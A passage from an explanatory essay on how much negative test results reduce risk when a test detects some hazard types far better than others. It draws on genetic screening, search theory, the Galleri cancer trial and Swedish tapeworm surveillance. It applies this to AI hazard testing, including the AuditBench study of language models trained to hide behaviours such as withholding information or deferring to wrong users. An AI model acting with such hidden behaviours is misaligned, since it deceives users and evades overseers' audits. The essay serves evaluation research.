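The choice between the models depends on how finding one type would change the probability of the others. If it would rule them out, as finding a wreck in one place rules out every other place, at most one type can be present. If it would not change their probabilities, the types are independent.

Genetic carrier screening is closer to the second case. It looks for variants that are usually harmless to the carrier but can cause disease in a child who inherits one from each parent. *Assessing clinical utility of preconception expanded carrier screening* reports a median of four disease-causing or probably disease-causing variants per person across 3,046 genes, so a person who carries one can also carry others.

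Genetic counsellors therefore calculate the risk remaining after a negative result separately for each gene. The usual method, according to *Narratives before numbers*, is to subtract the frequency of carriers that the test can detect from the frequency of carriers in the population. This gives π_i − π_i s_i, the numerator of the formula for independent types. Leaving out the denominator makes little difference when carriers are rare. Even for type A, whose prior is 10%, it would give 1.0% instead of 1.1%.

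Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, compared the two models on 20 difficult hospital cases in which autopsies had established the diagnosis. Eleven of the patients had more than one disorder. The independent model agreed better with the autopsies overall, but the exclusive model did better in some cases with a single disorder. For one patient with four disorders, the independent model gave five diseases a probability above 50%, while the exclusive model gave none, because its probabilities have to sum to 1 across all the diseases. Even the independent model ranked the true diagnosis 74th or lower in three cases. Most of the findings in these cases were positive, so the study is better evidence about which assumption suits patients than about how well either model handles negative results.

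Two hazard types that are found together aren't mutually exclusive, but they may not be independent either. Heckerman notes that some diseases cause others. Similarly, an AI model can have dangerous abilities in both biology and cyber, and the same general skill may contribute to both. When types share a cause, a negative result for one can lower the probability of another that the test cannot detect. This cannot happen if the types are assumed to be either exclusive or independent.

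Choosing the wrong one of the two models makes little difference when alarms are rare, as in the example of 4.5% versus 4.0%, but it matters a great deal when the priors are high. With priors of 50%, 30% and 20%, a negative result raises the probability of type C from 20% to 50% if exactly one type is present, but leaves it at 20% if the types are independent.

### What an overall figure hides

Suppose a tester reports only the test's average sensitivity, 0.6, and the hazard's new probability, 9.1%. A reader who assumed that the test detects every type equally well would put A at 4.5%, B at 2.7% and C at 1.8%. These figures also add up to 9.1%, apart from rounding, but the reader would rank the types in reverse order and think that C's probability had fallen by more than half when it had risen.

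Measured differences between AI auditing methods can be just as large. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, from a list of 14. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool.

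Those overall figures are close, but the detection rates for individual hidden behaviours differed. One behaviour was to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs without Petri and 37 of 64 with Petri. Another was to defer to users who were wrong, which the agent identified in 17 of 64 runs without Petri and 41 of 64 with Petri.

A success rate of this kind is only similar to a sensitivity, because the agent always made ten guesses and never reported finding nothing. But suppose someone checked all ten guesses for a model, found them all wrong, and had started out thinking each of the 14 behaviours equally likely, at 7.1%. Since each model had exactly one behaviour, the exclusive formula applies:

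| | Prior | After a failed audit without Petri | After a failed audit with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animals | 7.1% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Defers to users | 7.1% | 8.1% | 3.7% |

A failed audit without Petri nearly rules out the first behaviour and makes the second more probable, whereas a failed audit with Petri lowers the probability of both by roughly similar amounts. The 35.5% and 30.9% figures alone don't show this difference.

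Another drawback of an average sensitivity is that it depends on the priors of whoever calculates it, because each type is weighted by its prior. Two people with different priors will generally get different averages, even if they agree on the sensitivity for each type. Suppose a second reader also puts the hazard at 20% but divides it into 2% for A, 4% for B and 14% for C. This reader's average sensitivity is 0.19, so a negative result lowers the probability of the hazard only to 16.8%. Using the published average of 0.6 instead would lower it to 9.1%.

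Doctors make a version of this mistake, according to *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025). A doctor who suspects a blood clot in a leg estimates its probability from that patient's symptoms and history, but takes the sensitivity of ultrasound from a study that averaged over all kinds of patients. Severe clots are often easier to detect, so the sensitivity for this patient may be quite different, and combining the average with the patient's own prior usually gives a wrong answer. Weisenthal and Chowdhry want studies to report sensitivity for different kinds of patients, or to directly estimate the probability of disease after the test.

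Some fields already break sensitivity down by type. For instance, *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity* (2025) estimates how well a blood test for many cancers detects each tumour type at each stage. For AI, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a reporting form for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. For each model and category of harm, evaluators would record how often the procedure finds the harm in a positive control (a reference model known to have the capability) and how often it does so in a model whose risk is acceptable. These two rates give a likelihood ratio for that category. Kaur admits that the second rate, f, is hard to estimate, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious answer, because overstating f understates how much a negative result counts against the hazard.

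### Weighting the types by harm

Types also differ in how much damage they would do. Expected harm is the probability of each type multiplied by the harm it would cause, added up over the types. Let A and B each cause one unit of harm, and let C cause 1, 10 or 100 units. If at most one type can be present, a negative result changes the expected harm as follows:

| Harm from C | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Share due to C afterwards |
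|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.16 | 4.59 | 99% |

In all three rows the probability of a hazard falls from 20% to 9.1%, but expected harm falls by only about a tenth in the second row and rises by about a tenth in the third. In the third row, an alarm would have reduced expected harm to 1, because it would have meant that the hazard was A or B and therefore not C.

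The general rule has the same form as the rule for a single type. If h_i is the harm from type i, the harm-weighted sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities with each type weighted by π_i h_i instead of π_i. A negative result lowers expected harm only if this average is greater than a, the overall probability of an alarm. In the third row, the average is about 0.03 and a is 0.12, so a negative result raises expected harm. The two are equal when C is 21 times as harmful as the others.

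If the types are independent and their harms add up, a negative result can't raise expected harm. In the third case, expected harm would fall from 4.16 to 4.04, and C would still account for 99% of the remaining expected harm.

Harm also affects how strong a negative result needs to be before anyone should rely on it. Kaur derives the requirement from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if the posterior odds of the hazard are at most 1/L, so the negative result must have a likelihood ratio no greater than

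τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

Kaur's form treats each hazard type separately, so the threshold can differ between types. Suppose L is 10 for type A and 1,000 for type C, and the types are independent. Type A has prior odds of 1 to 9, so τ is 0.9, and the test's ratio of 0.1 is well below it. Type C has prior odds of 1 to 24, so τ is 0.024. A test without false alarms would have to detect type C at least 97.6% of the time to meet that threshold, but this test never detects type C.

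## How much do further negative results add?

A tester who gets a negative result can run the test again. Suppose that every run has the same sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, and that the runs miss hazards independently of one another. Each negative result then multiplies the odds of the hazard by the same likelihood ratio, and after n of them

posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))^n

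In the earlier example with s = 0.9, a second negative result would lower the probability from 2.6% to 0.3%. By this textbook rule, a tester who wants more certainty only has to keep testing.

The rule is correct for a test that detects every type of the hazard equally well. When sensitivity differs between types, using the average for s gives exactly the right answer for one run but underestimates the hazard's probability from the second run onwards.

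### Why the average can't be used twice

The test in the earlier example detects type A with sensitivity 0.9, type B with sensitivity 0.5 and type C never. The priors are 10%, 6% and 4%, at most one type can be present, and the test gives no false alarms. The average sensitivity, weighted by the priors, is 0.6, so the textbook rule would multiply the odds of a hazard by 0.4 for each negative result, or by 0.16 for two.

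To get the correct factor, follow each type separately. The test misses type i n times in a row with probability (1 − s_i)^n. For two runs, that is 0.01 for A, 0.25 for B and 1 for C. Type A accounts for half of the prior probability of a hazard, B for 30% and C for 20%, so the average chance of missing a hazard twice is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

Two negative results therefore leave the hazard at 6.5%, whereas the textbook rule gives 3.8%.

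The error always goes in this direction because of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above the curve. So if we average the heights of several points on it, the result is at least the height of the curve at their average position. The curve (1 − s)^n bends upwards when n is 2 or more, which gives

average of (1 − s_i)^n ≥ (1 − average of s_i)^n

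The two sides are equal only if every type has the same sensitivity. At the other extreme, suppose there are two equally likely types, and the test always detects one and never detects the other. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, so by the textbook rule two runs would miss a quarter of hazards. They would in fact miss half, because the second run can detect only the hazards that the first run detects.

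For two runs, the gap between the sides is the variance of the sensitivities, which is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12 for the test above. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, prove this for people looking for faults in software. They explain that if a method fails to find a fault, the fault is probably one that the method finds difficult, so a second attempt is also likely to fail. This happens even if the two attempts are independent for any particular fault. (A flaw shared by all runs of a test would make repetition worth even less.)

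The gap widens quickly as the negative results accumulate:

| Negative results so far | Hazard, following each type | Hazard, by the textbook rule | Average sensitivity of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.003% | 0.0007 |

After ten runs, the textbook rule understates the probability by a factor of about 1,800.

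The last column shows where the textbook rule goes wrong. The test is as good at detecting A and B on the tenth run as on the first, but each negative result makes those types less probable, so any hazard still present is increasingly likely to be one the test can't detect. Recalculating the average before every run fixes the rule. The odds start at 0.25, and the first three negative results multiply them by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85 in turn.

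### The floor

As n grows, (1 − s_i)^n shrinks towards zero for every type that the test can detect at all, but it stays at 1 for type C. Of 1,000 AI models with these priors, endless testing would eventually raise an alarm for all 100 with type A and all 60 with type B. It would never raise one for the 40 with type C or the 800 with no hazard. So the probability of a hazard can't fall below

0.04/(0.04 + 0.80) = 4.8%

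In general, the floor is the prior probability of the undetectable types divided by the sum of that probability and the prior probability of no hazard. False alarms would not change the floor if they were as frequent with type C present as with no hazard. If the types were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the floor would be 4%, the prior probability of type C.

Further negative results can't lower the floor, because it depends only on the priors. Someone who also started at 20%, but put 14 of those 20 percentage points on type C, would never get below 14.9%, however many negative results came in. Most of the drop towards the floor happens early. In the original example, five negative runs bring the probability of a hazard down to 5.0%, and the next five lower it by only 0.2 percentage points.

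A type of hazard that the test detects very rarely is almost as much of a problem as one it never detects. If the sensitivity for type C were 0.01 instead of zero, the probability of a hazard would have no floor, but it would still be 4.3% after ten negative results. Halving the odds of type C would take 69 negative results.

### When sensitivity varies continuously

A hazard may have so many forms that a curve describes the test's sensitivities to them better than a list does. The Beta distribution, a family of curves from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, is a convenient choice. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more weight near zero, on forms that the test hardly ever detects.

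Each negative result multiplies the weight at sensitivity s by 1 − s. The curve stays in the same family, but β goes up by one. After n negative results, the average sensitivity has therefore fallen to

α/(α + β + n)

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains this result for language models that try the same problems repeatedly. A problem corresponds to a hazard type and a correct answer to an alarm. The problems still unsolved after n rounds are mostly hard ones.

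The average chance of missing a hazard n times in a row is

average of (1 − s)^n = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + n)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large n, this is close to a constant times n^(−α), so it falls as a power of n and not exponentially. If α and β are both 1, every sensitivity from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the formula reduces to 1/(n + 1). To halve what remains, a tester has to roughly double the total number of runs. If α is 0.5, the tester has to quadruple it.

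The three tests below all have an average sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms, and the prior is 20%:

| Negative results | Every type has s = 0.5 | α = β = 1 | α = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.25% | 1.4% |

The tests leave indistinguishable probabilities of a hazard after one negative result, but after a hundred, the remaining probability depends on how much of the hazard lies in forms that each test almost never detects.

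*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) contains a more general theorem, again about language models making repeated attempts at problems. It concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate when failures are rare. This quantity falls as a power of the number of attempts if, and only if, the distribution of single-attempt success rates itself follows a power law near zero. The shape of the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the Beta distribution and compares the predicted decline with the results of several language models on difficult tasks. (It applies the distribution to failure rates instead of success rates, so its exponent is β.)

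Benchmark problems sometimes follow a Beta distribution, but hazards may not. The distribution also gives no weight to the worst case, a sensitivity of exactly zero, so it implies that the probability has no floor above zero. A run of negative results is poor evidence about whether the probability is falling slowly to zero or has stopped at a floor, because the two look much the same for a long time. Testing positive controls of the rarely detected types would be more informative.

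### Repeating a test or changing it

Suppose the tester has one negative result from the original test and can run one more test. A second test is available that detects type C with sensitivity 0.7 and never detects A or B. Under the original priors, its average sensitivity was 0.14. A negative result from it, had it been used first, would have left the probability of a hazard at 17.7%, compared with 9.1% after the original test.

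However, the second test is the better follow-up. Type C accounts for half of the remaining probability of a hazard, so the second test's average sensitivity has risen to 0.35, while the original test's has fallen to 0.30. A negative result from the second test would lower the probability of a hazard to 6.1%, compared with 6.5% for a repeat of the original. If the second test's sensitivity to type C were below 0.6, repeating the original test would be better.

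After these two different tests, the best choice is to return to the original one. Another negative result then lowers the probability of a hazard to 3.4%, which is lower than any number of repeats of the original test could bring it. This could change a decision about release. By Kaur's rule, a developer for whom releasing an unsafe model is 25 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the odds of a hazard to be at most 1 to 25. Repeating the original test never gets the odds below 1 to 20, but the three mixed runs get them to about 1 to 29.

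Littlewood and colleagues give the condition under which two different methods together do better than their averages suggest. The methods' chances of missing a fault must have a negative covariance, so that faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code and half to test how the programs functioned. They planted eight faults of kinds found in real signalling work in each of two simulated programs. The final analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

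The two groups had trouble with different faults. For example, 15% of checkers but 94% of testers missed one of the faults, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rates for each fault to calculate how many faults would escape two searches. The right-hand column below shows what one would predict from each method's average miss rate alone:

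| Two searches | Faults missed | Prediction from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Check the code twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Test the program twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Do one of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Checking was the better method on its own, but following it with the weaker method would catch more faults than checking again. The students did not search in pairs, so these results are calculated for randomly chosen pairs, and 16 planted faults are a small sample. Still, the prediction from the averages overestimated how many faults repeating either method would catch, as Jensen's inequality requires, and underestimated how many combining the two would catch.

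Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two methods are equally effective when applied twice, applying each once is better than applying either twice. Under similar assumptions, the best plan with more than two methods is to spread the runs as evenly as possible across all of them. They concede that real methods are seldom equally effective unless someone adjusts the effort spent on each.

They also give an example in which repeating one method works better than using two. Testers were better than checkers at finding faults that involved train subroutes. If such faults made up half of those in a new program, instead of a quarter, two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of faults and one round of each method would miss 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults within a class as equally hard to find, which makes repetition look better than it is. On the original faults, the same simplification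 gave a miss rate of 24.5% for two rounds of testing, while the full data gave 30.6%. An error of that size would easily reverse the 0.2 percentage point advantage of repeated testing in the example.

### Where to look next

People who search for lost or hidden objects have studied this choice since the Second World War, when the US Navy needed efficient ways to find enemy submarines. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) extends an earlier paper on how best to distribute effort. The resulting rule is to put the next unit of effort wherever it is most likely to find the target, given all the searches that have already failed.

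Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives the rule for a target hidden in one of several boxes. Box j contains the target with probability p_j, a look inside finds it with probability q_j if it is there, and each look takes time t_j. The m-th look in box j then has a value of

p_j(1 − q_j)^(m − 1) q_j / t_j

The searcher minimises the expected time to find the target by choosing the box with the highest value at every step. If two boxes are equally likely to hold the target, take equally long to search and have a detection chance of one half, a failed look in the first box lowers its probability to 1/3 and raises the other's to 2/3. The searcher should then look in the other box. If that look fails too, the boxes are equally likely again.

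In other cases, the searcher should look in the same place twice. *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) gives an example in which a target is in one cell with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2, and a sensor detects it 60% of the time when looking in the right cell. After one failed look in the first cell, the probability that the target is there is still about 62%, so the second look should also go there. Two looks in the first cell find the target with probability 0.67, compared with 0.60 for one look in each. After two failures, the first cell's probability is down to 39%, so the next look should go to the second cell.

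The same rule applies to hazard tests, even though there may be no hazard to find. That possibility lowers every test's chance of success by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. If the tests never raise false alarms, the best next test is the one with the highest chance of an alarm per unit of time. In the three-type example, this chance is 3.2% for the C test and 2.7% for a repeat of the original, so repeating the original would be better if the C test took more than about 17% longer. If the tests can raise false alarms and take equally long, the tester should choose the one with the lowest likelihood ratio for a negative result, calculated from its current average sensitivity.

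Repeating the test is therefore right when it still detects the most likely remaining types fairly well, or when the alternatives are expensive. It is also right when the test misses all types equally often, because misses are then due to chance and the textbook rule holds. If one type is much more harmful than the others, the tester can weight each chance of detection by the harm it would prevent. If type C is ten times as harmful as A or B, the C test would be worth almost twelve times as much as a repeat at equal cost.

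Search effort is often continuous, like hours of flying, and it can then help to split it between regions. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, advises searching the region where the target is most probable per unit of area until failure to find it there has lowered that probability to the level of the next region, and then searching both. In one example, a fifth of the search area has a 40% chance of containing the target. If the searchers can sweep half of the total area, they should spend nearly half of their effort on that fifth. If they can sweep less than about a quarter, they should spend all of it there, even though the target is more likely to be elsewhere.

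Lawrence Stone, who later helped map the Air France wreckage, generalised the conditions under which a single plan gives the best chance of detection at every moment of a search. Such a plan spreads effort so that a little more would be worth the same in every place it covers, and skips places where even the first effort would be worth less. Hong (2026) writes in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that these plans are the theoretical basis of the US Coast Guard's search planning system.

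Hong notes that the plan is best only under the searcher's own prior. A different plan may have a better chance of finding the target where it really is. In Braga's example, both looks are certain to miss a target in the second cell. Hong also proves that the true chance of detection approaches 1 as the search continues, so a bad prior delays detection but doesn't prevent it. That is reassuring only if searching in the right place can eventually find the target, which isn't true for a type of hazard that the test can never detect.

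Hong assumes that searchers know how well their sensor works, either from physics or from repeated trials. If they are wrong, the rule can mislead them indefinitely. Suppose the tester in the three-type example mistakenly believed that the original test detected type C half the time. After every negative result, the tester would calculate that another run of the original test was more likely to find a hazard than the C test, and so would never run the only test that could find type C.

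## What happens in fields that have measured their tests?

A tester who wrongly believes that a test can find type C will discover the mistake only by measuring how often the test detects type C. Medical researchers measure sensitivity by testing many people and waiting to see who turns out to have the disease. Veterinary authorities who want to show that a disease is absent usually have no infected animals to test, so they estimate sensitivity from foreign studies and expert opinion.

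### A blood test for many cancers

The American company GRAIL makes a blood test called Galleri that looks for many types of cancer at once. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, and the test looks for chemical marks on this DNA that are typical of cancer. If the result is positive, the test also predicts where in the body the cancer is.

Researchers tried the test in NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England's National Health Service (NHS). They took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77, tested the blood of a random half and stored the rest. Most participants gave two more samples at yearly intervals. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports how the test did in each of the three rounds.

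To check the results, the researchers searched the national cancer registry for diagnoses in the 12 months after each sample. If a participant was diagnosed in that time, an alarm counted as a detection and a negative result as a miss. Participants heard only about alarms, so a negative result couldn't discourage anyone from seeing a doctor. AI evaluators have no comparable way to check their results later.

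The test raised a false alarm for only 0.45% of people without cancer. Its sensitivity varied enormously between types, as the counts from all three rounds show:

| Cancer | Diagnosed within a year | Detected by the test | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and bile duct | 36 | 32 | 88.9% | 0.11 |
| Colon and rectum | 316 | 186 | 58.9% | 0.41 |
| Lung | 253 | 127 | 50.2% | 0.50 |
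| Breast | 357 | 56 | 15.7% | 0.85 |
| Prostate | 816 | 103 | 12.6% | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | 157 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.98 |
| All cancers | 3,051 | 937 | 30.7% | 0.70 |

A negative result lowered the estimated risk of a liver or bile duct cancer from about 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 49,000, but the risk of melanoma only from about 1 in 1,260 to 1 in 1,280. The test's sensitivity for liver and bile duct cancers is uncertain because it was estimated from only 36 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 96%, and even the bottom of that range is far above the sensitivity for melanoma.

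The test detected melanoma more often than it raised false alarms, so melanoma isn't quite a blind spot, but a person worried about melanoma learns almost nothing from a negative result. Prostate cancer made up 27% of all the cancers but 34% of the missed ones, because the test detected so many of the others.

### Why 98.98% is less reassuring than it sounds

Neal and colleagues also report the test's negative predictive value, the proportion of people with a negative result who did not have cancer. In the first round it was 98.98%. It was this high mainly because 98.40% of the people tested did not have cancer. A test that gave everyone a negative result would therefore have had a negative predictive value of 98.40%.

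Of all the people tested, 1.60% were diagnosed with cancer within a year, compared with 1.02% of those who tested negative. More than three fifths of the original risk therefore remained after a negative result.

The negative predictive value is even less informative for a single rare type of cancer. For melanoma it was 99.92%, the same as the chance before the test that a person did not have melanoma. Neal and colleagues warn against reading a negative result as ruling out any particular cancer.

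A second study of Galleri shows how the negative predictive value depends on who takes the test. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) describes PATHFINDER 2, for which GRAIL enrolled 35,878 people aged 50 or over in the United States and Canada. Each person took the test once, and for 32,007 of them the researchers could establish whether they had cancer within 12 months. The negative predictive value was 99.2%, higher than in England. But only 1.37% of these people had cancer, so most of the improvement came from the lower prior probability of cancer. The likelihood ratio of a negative result was 0.61, almost the same as the 0.63 in the first English round.

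Sensitivity was 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2 and 37.2% in that English round, with overlapping confidence intervals. Such similar results from two health systems are reassuring, but they are imperfect evidence that the test is stable, because the American researchers counted cancers that had come back after treatment, while the English registry records only new ones.

The American results also show how much an average sensitivity depends on which cancers it includes. It was 39.3% for all cancers, 47.5% without prostate cancers, and 54.9% without prostate or breast cancers. For a group of 12 cancers that cause about two thirds of US cancer deaths, it was 69.8%. All these figures come from the same set of blood samples. Someone who wants to know about pancreatic cancer needs the sensitivity for that cancer, not one of these averages.

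### Why sensitivity fell after the first round

In England, overall sensitivity fell from 37.2% in the first round to 27.1% in the second and 26.7% in the third. The false-alarm rate stayed between 0.40% and 0.50%, so a negative result became weaker evidence that the hazard was absent. The likelihood ratio for a negative result rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and then 0.74.

Neal and colleagues think the cancers changed, not the test. Nobody in the first round had taken the test before, so that round could find cancers that had been growing unnoticed for years. A year later, many of those had already been found. The remaining cancers were those that had recently become detectable, which may be less advanced, and those the first round had missed, which tend to be harder to detect (as with repeated tests of an AI model).

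The counts support this explanation. The test detected a cancer in 0.60% of people in the first round and 0.40% in the second, while the proportion with a missed cancer rose only from 1.01% to 1.09%. If the test had become worse at finding the same cancers, missed cancers would have risen by as much as detected cancers fell. They rose by less than half as much, so the first round probably found a backlog of detectable cancers that had built up before it.

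A change in the mix of common and deadly types could also lower the average, because the test is poor at detecting prostate and breast cancers. But sensitivity for the 12 deadly types combined also fell, from 63.4% to 47.6%, and was then 50.7%. So either the mix changed within that group too, or the individual cancers became harder to detect.

Part of the first-round figure may come from how the researchers determined who had cancer. Suppose someone has a slow cancer that would cause no symptoms for three years. If the test finds it, doctors diagnose it and it counts as a detection. If the test misses it, nobody diagnoses it within 12 months and the negative result counts as correct. This makes sensitivity look higher than it is, and the effect should be largest when there are many hidden cancers.

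*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors diagnosed about 1.21 times as many cancers in the tested half of the trial as in the untested half during the first round. Dividing the tested half's 1,127 cancers by 1.21 suggests that doctors would have diagnosed about 931 without the test. The test missed 708, so it detected roughly 223 of the 931, or 24%. This crude estimate suggests that the first round was less exceptional than 37.2% implies.

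Other errors make the test look worse than it is. A cancer that began after the blood sample was taken counts as a miss, although there was nothing to detect. Some false alarms were probably early detections. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in one of the next two rounds, 44 of them at the site the test had predicted.

A better check on negative results would be to examine the people who got them. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a 51-year-old firefighter who had a negative Galleri result but whose free MRI scan showed a very early kidney cancer. If he had been in the trial without the scan, and his cancer had caused no symptoms for a year, the researchers would have counted him as a correct negative.

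### Did detecting cancers help?

The trial failed in its main aim, which was to reduce the number of cancers first diagnosed at a late stage (stage III or IV). Sasieni and colleagues counted 706 people with late-stage cancers of the 12 deadly types in the tested half and 688 in the untested half, a rate ratio of 1.03 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The designers had hoped for a fall of about 20%. The tested half had fewer stage IV cancers (342 against 397) but more stage III cancers. The extra stage III cancers might otherwise have reached stage IV, and longer follow-up could show whether this is so.

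The trial's own website, NHS-Galleri, put the fall in stage IV cancers in its headline. But an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III...* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), said the answer to whether the test is ready for population-wide screening is "an unambiguous 'no.'"

GRAIL paid for the trial and shared responsibility for its design, conduct and analysis with a university trials unit. The American Society of Clinical Oncology published the interests of ten authors of a conference abstract on the main results. Three worked for GRAIL and owned its stock, five had consulted for the company or worked at institutions that received its research money, and two declared no relationships. These ties are a reason to be cautious about what the researchers chose to emphasise. They matter less for the sensitivities,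 because the diagnoses came from the NHS and its registry, and the company is unlikely to have chosen to publish a figure as low as 2.5%.

The missed aim shows that a well-measured test can still fail to improve what happens after testing, but it doesn't change how to interpret a negative result.

The trial also shows how quickly a negative result goes out of date. Nearly everyone who returned for the second round had tested negative a year earlier. Their risk of a diagnosis over the following year was 1.49%, almost as high as the 1.60% at the start, because new cancers had grown or become detectable in the meantime. After a third test, people with a negative result still had a risk of 1.14%. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios would have given an estimate of about 0.6%.

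### How a country shows that it is free of a disease

Animal health authorities have a formula for this kind of decay. They need it because a country free of a disease can restrict imports to keep it out, but must justify the restrictions with years of negative test results.

One example is the fox tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*, which lives in foxes and other members of the dog family, and whose larvae live in rodents. Humans can catch it too, and more than 90% of untreated patients die within ten years. As of 2009, Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway had never found it, and all three required owners to treat dogs for worms before bringing them in. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used ten years of negative results to calculate the probability that each country was free of the parasite.

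They used scenario trees, diagrams showing every path an animal can take from infection to detection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) calls this the current reference method. The calculation has five steps.

The first step is to decide how common the infection would be if it were present. This is called the design prevalence, P\*. It is needed because a sample of foxes can't rule out a parasite that infects only one fox. Wahlström and colleagues chose 1% for foxes and raccoon dogs, 0.24% for rodents, 0.02% for wild boar and 0.01% for pigs with access to pasture.

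Next, the analysts divide the animals into strata that differ in risk. Let stratum i make up a share w_i of the population and have relative risk R_i. The probability that an animal in it is infected is then

P_i = P\* × R_i / Σ w_j R_j

Dividing by the sum keeps the average across the whole population at P\*.

The third step is to multiply the probabilities of all the events needed to detect an infected animal. For a Swedish pig, the most likely values were a 10% chance that a meat inspector would notice the liver damage, a 20% chance that the inspector would send a sample to a laboratory, and a 40% chance that the laboratory would recognise the parasite. The detection probability d_i is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8%.

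The fourth step combines all the animals. If the authorities test n_i animals in stratum i, and the animals are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is

S = 1 − Π (1 − P_i d_i)^(n_i)

This is the sensitivity of the whole year's surveillance, with the entire country in the place of a single patient.

Finally, Bayes' rule gives the probability of freedom. Authorities investigate every alarm until they have confirmed or dismissed it, so the false-alarm rate is zero. If p is the prior probability that the country is infected, then after a year of negative results

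P(free) = (1 − p)/(1 − pS)

Sweden tested 305 foxes in 2009. If the laboratory detects 80% of infected foxes, a round figure close to Wahlström's, each fox from an infected country has a 0.8% chance of testing positive. The chance that at least one of the 305 tests positive is then S = 1 − 0.992^305, or 91%. Starting from p = 50%, a single year without a positive test would raise the probability that the country is free to 92%.

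### How negative evidence decays

A country that was free in December may not be free the following year. Let q be the probability of infection after one year's tests and r the probability that the infection arrives and establishes itself during the next year. The prior for that next year is

p = q + r − qr

The parasite's main route into Sweden was a dog whose owner had ignored the import rules. The most likely values were a 45% chance that at least one infected dog would arrive in a given year, a 60% chance that it would shed enough eggs, and a 50% chance that it would do so where foxes and rodents could sustain the parasite. Multiplying these gives r = 13.5%.

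With 305 negative foxes every year, the probabilities develop like this:

| Year | Infected, before the year's tests | Free, after the year's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 98.5% |

After the third year, each round of testing only replaces the confidence that the previous twelve months have worn away. Setting one year's result equal to the next gives the level at which this happens:

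P(free) = (S − r)/(S(1 − r))

If S is no greater than r, the probability of freedom instead falls towards zero, however many years of negative results accumulate. If testing stops, the probability falls by 13.5% of its current value each year, so from 98.5% it would drop below 50% in five years.

Norwegian laboratories tested few or no foxes in most years up to 2006, and the country's calculated probability of freedom stayed between 47% and 66%. They tested 539 foxes in 2007, and by the end of 2009 the probability had risen to 98%.

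Decay also makes the initial probability of infection unimportant. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered it from 50% to 20%, the results for 2009 didn't change. In the three-type example, by contrast, the prior for type C set a floor that no amount of testing could lower.

The least reliable number in these calculations is usually r. Meletis and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate from data, because a disease-free country has had so few introductions to count.

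### What the Swedish finding showed

The calculated probability of being free of the parasite at the end of 2009 was 99% for Sweden and 98% for Finland and Norway. In 2011, Sweden reported its first case, in a red fox.

That doesn't prove the calculation wrong. By the study's estimate, the parasite had a 13.5% chance of arriving in any given year after 2009. It could also have been in the country for some time in fewer than 1% of foxes, and the model would still have classed Sweden as free of it.

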